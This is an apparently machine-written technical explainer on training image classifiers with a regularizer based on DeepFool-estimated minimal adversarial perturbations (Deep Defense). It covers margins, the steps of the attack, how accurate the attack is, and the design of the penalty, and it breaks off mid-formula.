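# Training classifiers with the norm of an approximate minimal adversarial perturbation as a regularizer

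## Adversarial perturbations, margins and the idea of penalizing short ones

Training with a perturbation regularizer can make image classifiers harder to fool. For each training example, the method estimates the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction, and adds a penalty to the training loss when that change is short. Over many updates, the penalty pushes the network toward parameters for which an attacker must alter an image more to change the prediction. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) introduced the version that much later work extends, and it uses an existing attack called DeepFool to estimate the smallest change.

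Neural networks that label ordinary photographs accurately will often mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture that a network labels "whale" and, after a slight alteration, "turtle". Such an alteration can be a thousand times smaller in magnitude than the image, according to Yan and colleagues. Random noise of that size does much less harm than a change computed from the network.

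### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier here means a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one number for each class. These numbers are its scores, or logits, $z_1(x), \ldots, z_K(x)$, and its prediction is the class with the highest one. If $y$ is the true class, the logit margin is the lead of the true class over its best rival:

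$$f(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

It is positive when the network classifies the input correctly and negative when the network is wrong. The points where it is zero are ties, and they form the decision boundary, a surface in input space that separates class $y$ from the other classes.

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that carries an input across such a boundary, so that the network's prediction for $x + \delta$ differs from its prediction for $x$. Most inputs have a great many of these. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the shortest, and its length is the margin, which the rest of this account writes as $\rho(x)$:

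$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the prediction at } x+\delta \text{ differs from the prediction at } x$$

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also describes the margin as the largest radius around $x$ within which no perturbation changes the prediction.

Which perturbation is shortest depends on the norm used to measure length. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry. The two can rank perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ length of about 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation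 whose length is 1 in both norms. The second perturbation is smaller than the first in the $\ell_2$ norm but more than thirty times larger in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A margin measured in one norm therefore can't be used as a substitute for a margin measured in the other.

For a linear classifier anyone can compute the margin by hand. Suppose $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. A perturbation of length $t$ can lower $f$ by at most $t\,\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which measures the most that a change of length one can achieve:

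$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w^\top v$$

The attacker has to bring $f$ to zero, so the distance to the boundary is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_*$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who may move every entry of $x$ by a fixed amount can use every entry of $w$ to change $f$.

For example, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ has a logit margin of 20 at the point $(6, 3)$. The $\ell_2$ norm of $(3, 4)$ is 5 and its $\ell_1$ norm is 7, so the boundary lies 4 units away in $\ell_2$ and about 2.9 in $\ell_\infty$.

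Deep networks have no such formula, and Ngnawé and colleagues describe the exact margin as intractable to compute in general, so it has to be estimated. Any adversarial example an attack finds gives an upper bound, since the boundary can be no farther away than that example. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks for this purpose. Formal verification can provide lower bounds, but Guo and Zhang (2021) note in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* that most such techniques are hard to extend to large networks and datasets.

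The cheap alternative is to treat the network as if it were linear near $x$. The input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists how fast the logit margin changes as each pixel changes. (Training also uses gradients, but those are with respect to the weights, and keeping the two apart matters a good deal later on.) Putting the input gradient in the place of $w$ gives the linearized distance:

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_*}$$

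The linearized distance to the decision boundary is exact for a linear network and an estimate for any other. With a single input and $f(x) = x^2 - 1$, the linearized distance at $x = 3$ is 8/6, or about 1.3, but the true distance is 2. If a function flattens out away from the boundary, the estimate is too long instead. The length of a successful attack is an upper bound on the margin, but the linearized distance is neither an upper nor a lower bound. DeepFool improves the estimate by linearizing again at each new point until the prediction changes.

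With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the true class leads class A by 2 points and class B by 3, and each unit of movement reduces the lead over A by 1 point and the lead over B by 3. The boundary with B is then 1 unit away, and the boundary with A is 2 units away. A careful estimate requires computing the distance to each rival class's boundary and keeping the smallest, which takes a gradient for every class.

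### A big lead in score is not a big distance

The logit margin depends on the scale of the network's scores, so it can't replace distance as a training objective, even though it would be far simpler to use because the network already computes the scores. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by ten multiplies all the scores by ten, and with them the logit margin at every input. The predictions and the decision boundary stay the same, and every adversarial perturbation that worked before still works. In the linear example, $f$ goes from 20 to 200 and the norm of $w$ from 5 to 50, so the distance is still 4.

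Standard training encourages this because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, falls as the lead of the true class grows. On examples that the network already classifies correctly, the loss can keep falling just because the scores get larger. A penalty on small logit margins could be reduced in the same way.

A score lead becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast the scores can change. If the lead at $x$ is $q(x)$ and it changes by at most $L$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance (a Lipschitz constant), then no perturbation shorter than $q(x)/L$ can flip the prediction, a known result that *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) restates. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both $q(x)$ and $L$ by ten, so the bound doesn't change. The linearized distance has the same form but replaces $L$, which limits the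 slope everywhere, with the slope at one point. This makes it less conservative and much easier to compute.

Many methods before 2018 spread the classes apart in feature space, the space of a network's internal representations. But a nonlinear network stretches some distances and squeezes others between its input and those representations, so margins in feature space, like margins at the output, may not reflect margins in input space. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) gives this distortion as the reason for working directly in input space.

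Still, the two kinds of margin are often correlated in practice. Ngnawé and colleagues studied robustly trained networks and found that, in nearly all of them, the inputs with small logit margins were generally also the ones close to the boundary. This finding concerns the ranking of inputs within one network, so the scaling argument still holds and scores from different networks remain incomparable. The two clear exceptions had both been trained to enlarge input-space margins. Training that acts on distance may leave the scores freer to vary independently of it, though two networks are weak evidence for this.

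### Two ways to train against perturbations

The standard defence picks a radius $\epsilon$ in advance and trains on the worst input within that radius of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

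In this objective for fixed-radius adversarial training, $L$ is the ordinary loss and the expectation is over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that attack.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate the solution. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and, whenever one leaves the allowed region, returns to the nearest point inside it.

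The perturbation regularizer starts from the distance. It keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered examples and adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_i R\big(\hat\rho_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

In this formula $\hat\rho_\theta(x_i)$ is the estimated margin of example $i$. The penalty function $R$ decreases as the margin grows, so it penalizes examples near the boundary more. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. Yan and colleagues write $R$ as an increasing function of the perturbation's negative length, relative to the size of the image, which has the same effect. The formula applies to examples that the network classifies correctly. A misclassified example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where a larger distance is worse, and methods differ in how they treat such examples.

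The main difficulty is that the estimated margin depends on the weights $\theta$, because the attack that produces it uses the network's scores and input gradients. Reducing the penalty by gradient descent therefore requires the derivative of the perturbation's length with respect to the weights, which means differentiating through the attack. Fixed-radius training doesn't require this, because once the attack has found its worst input, the training step treats that input as an ordinary example.

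An attack with a fixed radius $\epsilon$ perturbs every example within the same limit, whatever its margin. It pushes an example with a margin of $\epsilon/10$ far past the boundary and cannot get one with a margin of $3\epsilon$ across at all. The regularizer instead measures each example's own distance to the boundary and needs no $\epsilon$. However, the choice of $\lambda$ and the shape of $R$ still determine how large a margin is enough, and some versions bring back an explicit target. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) gives a general form for these methods in which the added term typically includes a minimum margin $\gamma$ that training should maintain.

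Both approaches are limited by the accuracy of the attack they use. If PGD misses the worst input within the radius, the network trains on an input that is too easy. If the attack overestimates the margin, the penalty is too small, and the regularizer treats an example near the boundary as if it were farther away.

Experiments on these methods often use three image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is a much larger set of full-sized photographs, usually classified into a thousand categories.

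### Where the idea came from

Maximizing the distance to the boundary predates deep learning. The support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, chooses the linear boundary that separates two classes and is farthest from the nearest training point. Guo and Zhang explain that it does this by minimizing $\|w\|$ while keeping the score of every training example at 1 or more on the correct side. This constraint fixes the scale of the scores, so the distance can increase only if $\|w\|$ decreases. For deep networks there was no such formula to minimize, and much of the early work on them used margins in the scores or the features instead.

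The linearized distance for deep networks appeared twice in November 2015. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it as the repeated step of DeepFool, mainly to measure robustness. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, derived it for a general norm, with class probabilities in place of logits. Their training objective was a min-max problem with a fixed radius, an early form of the one above. In training, they kept the direction of the linearized perturbation but rescaled it to the preset length, which discarded the distance that a perturbation regularizer penalizes. Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, maximized the geometric margin and presented their objective as a generalization of the support vector machine's.

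*Deep Defense* followed in February 2018, using the multi-step DeepFool estimate and backpropagating through all of its steps. In March 2018 Elsayed and colleagues, working independently, proposed a penalty on the one-step linearized distance, which they also applied at hidden layers. Guo and Zhang, two of the three people behind *Deep Defense*, regard that method as a simplified and more efficient version of their own. In 2019 the *Deep Defense* team published *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, which kept the differentiable attack but used it to improve accuracy on ordinary unseen images. Later methods still aimed for larger input-space margins but found the boundary differently. Ding and colleagues used a variant of PGD in MMA training, and Xu and colleagues used a minimum-distance attack called FAB in DyART.

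## Computing the perturbation with unrolled DeepFool steps

Each DeepFool step moves the input to the decision boundary of a linear approximation of the network. The total move is the perturbation, and its length is the estimated margin $\hat\rho(x)$.

### A single step

Start with two classes, so that there is only one boundary, and write $g = \nabla_x f(x)$ for the input gradient. For a small move $r$,

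$$f(x+r) \approx f(x) + g^\top r.$$

The right-hand side is zero on a flat surface, and the step should be the shortest $r$ that reaches it. Any $r$ is the sum of a part parallel to $g$ and a part at right angles to $g$. The second part leaves $g^\top r$ unchanged and only adds length, so the shortest $r$ has none of it. Putting $r = -t\,g$ into the equation gives $f(x) - t\,\|g\|_2^2 = 0$, and therefore

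$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g.$$

The length of this step is $|f(x)|/\|g\|_2$, the linearized distance in the $\ell_2$ norm. For the linear classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ at the point $(6, 3)$, the step is $-\frac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (-2.4, -3.2)$, which ends on the boundary at $(3.6, -0.2)$. Because the gradient's norm is in the denominator, the step becomes extremely long where the input gradient is tiny, which causes the instability discussed later.

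For other norms the shortest possible step has length $|f(x)|/\|g\|_*$, as it does for a linear classifier. For the $\ell_p$ norm, with $q = p/(p-1)$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive a step that achieves this minimum:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|g\|_q^q}\; |g|^{q-1} \odot \operatorname{sign}(g)$$

The absolute value, the power, the sign and the product $\odot$ apply entry by entry. With $p = 2$, this reduces to the earlier formula. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $q = 1$ and the step becomes $-\frac{f(x)}{\|g\|_1}\operatorname{sign}(g)$, which changes every pixel by the same amount. In the linear example, both coordinates fall by $20/7$, or about 2.86.

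### Several classes and several steps

With more than two classes, let $c$ be the class that the network predicts at the original input. Each other class $k$ has a score difference $f_k = z_c - z_k$ with gradient $g_k = \nabla_x f_k$. If the network were linear, the region where it predicts $c$ would be a polyhedron, and the shortest path out would cross the nearest face. DeepFool approximates the true region by such a polyhedron at the current point and steps towards the nearest face.

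The full procedure takes an input $x$, a limit of $u$ steps and a small overshoot $\eta$:

1. Set the perturbation $\delta$ to zero and record the predicted class $c$ at $x$.
2. Compute the scores at $x + \delta$. If the highest one no longer belongs to $c$, or if $u$ steps are complete, go to 5.
3. For every rival $k$, compute $f_k$ and $g_k$ at $x + \delta$, and find the rival with the smallest $|f_k|/\|g_k\|_*$.
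4. Add the step for that rival to $\delta$ and return to 2.
5. Multiply $\delta$ by $1 + \eta$ and return it. Its norm is $\hat\rho(x)$.

The overshoot is needed because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set $\eta = 0.02$, which lengthens the result by 2%. In *Deep Defense*, Yan and colleagues define the perturbation as the sum of the steps, with no overshoot. They also choose the target class differently for inputs that the network already misclassifies, as the next section explains.

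The estimate is the length of the summed perturbation, which can be less than the sum of the step lengths if the steps point in different directions. The algorithm picks the nearest rival class again at every step, so one step may move toward "cat" and the next toward "dog". Computing the gradients for all the rivals at each step is practical with ten classes but takes a lot of computation with a thousand, unless the implementation considers only the few highest-scoring ones.

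Unrolling DeepFool means writing its steps out as one computation. Each step evaluates the network and its input gradient, so a run of $u$ steps is like a network containing $u$ copies of the original with shared weights. Yan and colleagues built it this way, with an attack module that repeats for each step and outputs one piece of the perturbation.

### A worked example

A simple function shows how the estimate behaves, and later sections use it again:

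$$f(x) = a\,(\|x\|_2^2 - b)$$

Take $a = b = 1$ and the point $x = (2, 0)$. The boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the true distance is 1. The input gradient is $2a\,x$, and the DeepFool step works out as

$$r = -\frac{\|x\|_2^2 - b}{2\,\|x\|_2^2}\; x.$$

The scale $a$ has cancelled, so it affects neither the steps nor the estimate. Three steps from $(2, 0)$ give the following:

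| Step | Starting point | $f$ | Gradient norm | Step length | Estimated distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 0.975 |
| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 0.9997 |

The error falls from 0.25 to 0.025 and then to 0.0003. Newton's method for finding the zero of a function typically converges this fast, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that for two classes DeepFool is Newton's method applied to one equation with many unknowns.

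All three estimates are too short because the function is steeper at each starting point than it is on average between that point and the boundary. The final point is still just outside the circle, so the prediction has not changed. Multiplying the final perturbation by 1.02 increases its length to about 1.02, which moves the point across the boundary.

Starting inside the circle produces the opposite error. At $(0.5, 0)$ the value of $f$ is $-0.75$ and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the first step moves outward by 0.75 and lands at $(1.25, 0)$. The algorithm stops there because the prediction has changed. The true distance to the circle is 0.5, so the estimate is 50% too long.

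A one-step estimate can be larger or smaller than the true distance. The length of the final perturbation is an upper bound on the margin only if the perturbation flips the prediction. If the algorithm reaches its step limit without a flip, the length is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Neither outcome provides a certificate, meaning a proof that no shorter adversarial perturbation exists, because the boundary may be closer in a direction the steps did not explore.

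The basic algorithm does not enforce the minimum and maximum pixel values of an image, so the perturbed input may not be a valid image. The shortest perturbation that respects these limits may be longer than the estimate.

### How many steps it takes

DeepFool usually changes an ordinary network's prediction in a few steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed fewer than three steps in their experiments. In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan and colleagues report that DeepFool converged within three steps on every MNIST image for a five-layer LeNet, a small convolutional network, and within six steps on 99.63% of ImageNet images for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They therefore set $u = 6$ for training.

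For the remaining 0.37%, about one image in 270, the regularizer uses the length of a perturbation that has not flipped the prediction. This share may grow during training, since the counts come from networks before regularization and the penalty is meant to push boundaries away. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives some evidence of this. On ImageNet, DeepFool needed 23 gradient computations per image for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 34 for an adversarially trained one. On an MNIST network trained for robustness with interval bound propagation, a method that computes guaranteed ranges for the scores, DeepFool flipped only 93.4% of predictions.

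Fast convergence also doesn't guarantee a short perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove for two classes that DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if one lies near enough to the input and the input gradient nearby is neither too small nor changing too fast. They don't prove that this is the closest boundary point. For the multi-class case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and not guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation.

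### Batch normalization

DeepFool treats the decision boundary as fixed when it estimates an input's distance to it. Batch normalization, a common layer in image classifiers, violates this assumption during training because it makes an example's scores depend on the other examples in its batch. The layer subtracts each internal feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated from the current batch.

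Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and predicts "positive" when that number is above the batch mean. In a batch of 1 and 3, the mean is 2, so the input 3 is one unit from the boundary. In a batch of 2 and 3, the mean is 2.5, so the same input is only half a unit from the boundary, although the classifier's weights haven't changed. The attack adds to this problem because it perturbs all the examples in a batch in parallel, and each perturbation shifts the mean for the others.

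Yan and colleagues used two remedies. On MNIST, and for one of their CIFAR-10 architectures, they replaced batch normalization with group normalization, which computes its statistics from groups of features within a single example. They found that this had little effect on the error rates of the unregularized networks. For the ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10, they froze the batch-normalization layers during both training and testing, so that each layer applied a fixed shift and scale. Freezing is convenient for fine-tuning because the network already has suitable statistics, which a network trained from scratch would lack.

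### How far DeepFool overshoots the shortest perturbation

In 2015 DeepFool looked close to optimal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the slower optimization attack from the first work on adversarial examples, and DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller on every network where they ran both. On NIN, a CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's norm with DeepFool, which took about one second per image, and 2.4% with the older attack, which took more than 50 seconds.

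Yan and colleagues later measured the same small networks with both DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a short perturbation by running a gradient-based optimizer many times. On MNIST, the mean $\ell_2$ distances were nearly the same, at 0.81 for DeepFool and 0.84 for Carlini–Wagner on a fully connected network, and 1.48 and 1.40 on LeNet. After training with the regularizer, the LeNet distances were 2.05 and 1.84, so DeepFool's excess over Carlini–Wagner grew from about 6% to 11%. On two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool found much shorter perturbations than Carlini–Wagner (0.18 against 0.29 on one of them), so the Carlini–Wagner results there were too far from the minimum to test DeepFool's accuracy.

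This has changed with newer attacks and larger networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original DeepFool paper, compared DeepFool with six other attacks that search for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation. The table gives the median lengths, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | Shortest found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
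| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 1.7 |
| MNIST, interval bound propagation | 5.31 (43) | 1.26 (1,000) | 4.2 |

Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, found the shortest perturbations in the first three rows. Another attack, ALMA, found the shortest in the last row, where SuperDeepFool came close with 1.37 after 52 gradient computations. The true ratios could be even higher, because the shortest perturbation found by any attack is only an upper bound on the margin.

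Some of the excess comes from going too far in the chosen direction. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most could lose about a tenth of their length before they stopped changing the predicted class. A search along the line between the original input and the perturbed one would remove this part of the excess. But a tenth is far too little to explain ratios of three or four, so most of the excess must come from the direction.

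The perturbation to the closest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient there. DeepFool doesn't enforce this condition, because each step minimizes the distance to the linearized boundary from the current point, not from the original input. The problem doesn't arise on the circle, where the gradients along DeepFool's path all lie on the same line through the centre. On the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 1$, starting from $(2, 1)$, the first two steps cover the whole vertical distance and the rest move horizontally. DeepFool ends at $(1, 0)$, a distance of 1.41 from the start, whereas the closest boundary point is about 1.35 away. The perturbation is at 45 degrees to the gradient at $(1, 0)$, so the cosine between them is 0.71 instead of 1.

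This makes a difference of only 5% in two dimensions, but an image has thousands. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the same cosine on CIFAR-10 networks and found an average of 0.89 for LeNet, 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WideResNet-28-10. DeepFool's direction is thus nearly right on small networks like those used in early experiments, but mostly wrong on deeper ones. SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with a projection. Once DeepFool has reached the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient there, keeps only the part of the perturbation parallel to that gradient, and continues from the resulting point. This raised the cosine to 0.80 on the WideResNet.

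Linear steps go wrong because the network is curved, and their error depends on how fast the input gradient changes relative to its size. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report an average of 74 for this ratio in a standard CIFAR-10 network, against 4.3 and 1.7 in two adversarially trained ones. With a ratio of 74, the curved part of the function can, in the worst direction, match the linear part after a move of $2/74$, or 0.027, which is less than a third of the median margin of 0.09 in the table. With a ratio of 1.7, the corresponding move is about 1.2, which fits the smaller excess on the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

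The decision boundaries show a similar pattern. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the normally trained network it bent away on average, while adversarial training made it flatter. A regularizer with similar effects would make its own distance estimates more accurate as training proceeds, though the LeNet figures above suggest the opposite.

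In the broadest comparison so far, *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 attack implementations under a common limit of 2,000 passes through the network. For each attack, they plot the share of images that the network still classifies correctly against the allowed perturbation size, and measure the area above the curve. An attack's optimality is this area as a percentage of the area obtained by using the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. On five CIFAR-10 networks, two versions of $\ell_2$ DeepFool were among the five worst entries, with an average optimality of 40.6% for the Foolbox library's version and 32.3% for ART's. The top attack, DDN, reached 92.9%. These percentages don't translate directly into ratios of perturbation length, and ART's score is low partly because its version found no adversarial example for 15% of the images.

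In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, DeepFool's 46.8% was lower than single-step FGSM's 62.9%, even though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found in 2015 that DeepFool's $\ell_\infty$ perturbations were about half the size of FGSM's or smaller. The two studies set FGSM's radius differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one radius for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, while Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest radius at which FGSM succeeded.

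DeepFool's advantage is its speed. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, the Foolbox version took 21 seconds and DDN took 278. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks estimate the margin more precisely, but justify using DeepFool because it needs less computation. This was a reasonable choice when the main alternative was Carlini–Wagner, which used 90,000 gradient computations per image on the WideResNet. SuperDeepFool weakens the argument, since it found perturbations about a third as long as DeepFool's with 25 gradient computations instead of 14.

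## Turning the perturbation norm into a loss term

DeepFool returns one estimated margin for each example. To train on these margins, a designer has to choose a penalty function $R$, a way of combining the penalties across a batch, and a rule for examples that the network misclassifies. In one MNIST experiment, a linear $R$ gave a higher test error than training the same network without a penalty, while an exponential $R$ cut the error almost in half.

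### The Deep Defense objective

In *Deep Defense*, Yan and colleagues measure each perturbation relative to the size of the image, $s_i = \hat\rho_\theta(x_i)/\|x_i\|_2$, and minimize

$$\sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} e^{-c\,s_i} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} e^{\,d\,s_i}$$

Here $L$ is usually cross-entropy. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the examples that the network currently classifies correctly and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the rest, so an example can move between them from one training step to the next. The constants $\lambda$, $c$ and $d$ are positive.

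Dividing by $\|x_i\|_2$ turns the margin into a fraction of the image's norm. Since the image doesn't depend on the weights, the division only changes how much each example counts. If two images have the same margin, the one with larger pixel values has a smaller $s_i$ and therefore a larger penalty. The ratio also depends on how the pixels are encoded, because swapping black and white changes an image's norm without making it easier or harder to attack. In their 2019 paper, Yan and colleagues dropped the division and used the perturbation's absolute norm, which is what margin theory deals with.

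Since a larger distance is worse for a misclassified example, the sign in its exponent is positive, and the penalty falls as the example gets closer to the boundary. The attack changes too. Ordinary DeepFool heads for the nearest rival class, so for a cat that the network labels "dog" it might find the boundary with "fox", and moving that boundary closer would not help. Yan and colleagues instead fix the true class as the target at every step. (The text of the 2019 paper states the two directions the wrong way round, but its formula agrees with the one above.)

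The two exponentials form one continuous, decreasing function of $m$, the relative distance taken as positive on the correct side of the boundary and negative on the wrong side. The penalty is $e^{-dm}$ on the wrong side and $e^{-cm}$ on the correct side. It equals 1 at the boundary, where its steepness changes abruptly from $d$ to $c$.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues used $\lambda = 15$, $c = 25$ and $d = 5$, except that one CIFAR-10 network, NIN, had $c = 70$. For ImageNet they used $\lambda = 5$, $c = 500$ and $d = 5$. The penalty affects the weights through its slope in $s$, which has magnitude $\lambda c\,e^{-cs}$ for a correctly classified example. This slope shrinks by a factor of $e$ each time $s$ grows by $1/c$, so $c$ sets a length scale, which helps explain why its values differ so much. With $c = 25$, the slope is about 90 times as large for an image at $s = 0.02$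 as for one at $s = 0.2$.

ImageNet networks need a larger $c$ because their relative margins are much smaller. The table uses the average $s$ that Yan and colleagues measured on test images before applying the regularizer. The last column is $e^{-cs}$ at that average.

| Network | Average $s$ | $c$ | Push relative to an image on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.111 | 25 | 0.06 |
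| MNIST, LeNet | 0.205 | 25 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.026 | 25 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 0.042 | 70 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0030 | 500 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.0016 | 500 | 0.44 |

If $c$ had stayed at 25 for ResNet-18, the last entry would be 0.96, and the penalty would barely distinguish a typical image from one near the decision boundary. A very large $c$, by contrast, makes the penalty negligible for nearly every correctly classified image.

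Yan and colleagues varied $c$ from 5 to 45 on LeNet, with $\lambda$ at 5, 15 or 25. Larger values of $c$ gave better accuracy on unaltered images but less robustness, while $c = 5$ gave high robustness but low accuracy. When $c$ is small, training keeps increasing the distance to the boundary even for images already far from it, which raises the average distance but competes with the classification loss.

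The value of $d$ made little difference on MNIST, where the original networks already classified 98 to 99% of test images correctly and $\mathcal{F}$ was presumably small. The second sum should also have little effect on ImageNet, even though ResNet-18 misclassifies about 30% of the validation images. With $d = 5$ and $c = 500$, the push on a misclassified image is only about 2% of the push on a typical correct one. The regularizer therefore acts almost entirely on images that the network already classifies correctly, and the others are left to the cross-entropy term.

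### Why a linear penalty fails

The obvious choice is $R(t) = t$, which rewards distance directly. Yan and colleagues found that a few extremely robust examples then dominated the regularizer, which made a reasonable trade-off between robustness and accuracy hard to reach. Every extra unit of distance gets the same reward, so the optimizer increases distance wherever that is easiest, which may well be on examples that no attacker could plausibly flip. The reward also has no upper limit, so the penalty never levels off.

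For a linear classifier, Yan and colleagues worked out exactly where this leads. Take two classes labelled $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$, let $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and set $\lambda = c = d = 1$. A correctly classified positive example contributes $-f(x_i)/\|w\|_2$ to the regularizer. A misclassified positive example contributes its distance with a plus sign, but $f$ is negative there, so the contribution is again $-f(x_i)/\|w\|_2$. Negative examples contribute $+f(x_i)/\|w\|_2$ in both cases. Only the direction of $w$ matters, so its length can be set to 1, and the regularizer becomes

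$$w^\top\Big(\sum_{y_i=-1} x_i - \sum_{y_i=+1} x_i\Big) + b\,(n_- - n_+),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the two classes. If they are equal, the last term vanishes. The minimum is then at a $w$ that points from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class, and the decision boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two means. A point next to the boundary has no more influence on this result than one a hundred times farther away.

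The formula also fails to constrain $b$ properly. When the classes are of equal size, $b$ drops out, so the regularizer doesn't depend on where the boundary sits along that line. When they are unequal, the regularizer can keep decreasing as $b$ grows, even once the classifier assigns every example to the larger class. Only the ordinary classification loss prevents this.

Yan and colleagues illustrated the problem with points spread evenly over two tall, thin rectangles. One class has a horizontal coordinate of about $-1$ and vertical coordinates from $-4$ to $2$, and the other has a horizontal coordinate of about $1$ and vertical coordinates from $-2$ to $4$. A vertical line halfway between them separates the classes with a margin of about $1$. But the class means are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so minimizing the linear penalty gives a boundary tilted by 45 degrees. If that boundary passes through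 the origin, it misclassifies a sixth of each class.

They trained linear classifiers on 200 points per class using only the regularizer, and the averaged linear penalty did produce roughly this tilted boundary. Exponential and inverse penalties gave larger margins and better test accuracy. A calculation for the idealized rectangles shows why. It ignores their slight width, uses the signed distance from each point to the boundary, and sets $c = d = 1$ in the exponential penalty.

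| Boundary through the origin | Average distance | Smallest distance | Average exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Tilted by 45 degrees | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.47 |
| Tilted by about 15 degrees | 1.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The tilted boundary has a larger average distance even though it misclassifies points, because the large distances at the far ends of the rectangles more than offset the errors. The exponential penalty reverses this ranking. It is smallest at a tilt of about 15 degrees, where the classifier makes no mistakes but has only about half of the largest possible margin. A larger $c$ would bring the boundary closer to vertical.

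### Averaging or taking the minimum

Another remedy is to penalize only the examples closest to the boundary. In the 2019 method, Adversarial Margin Maximization (AMM), Yan and colleagues justify this with an older theorem about generalization, the gap between a classifier's training error and its error on new data. If every training example has a margin above $\gamma$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ this gap is at most

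$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

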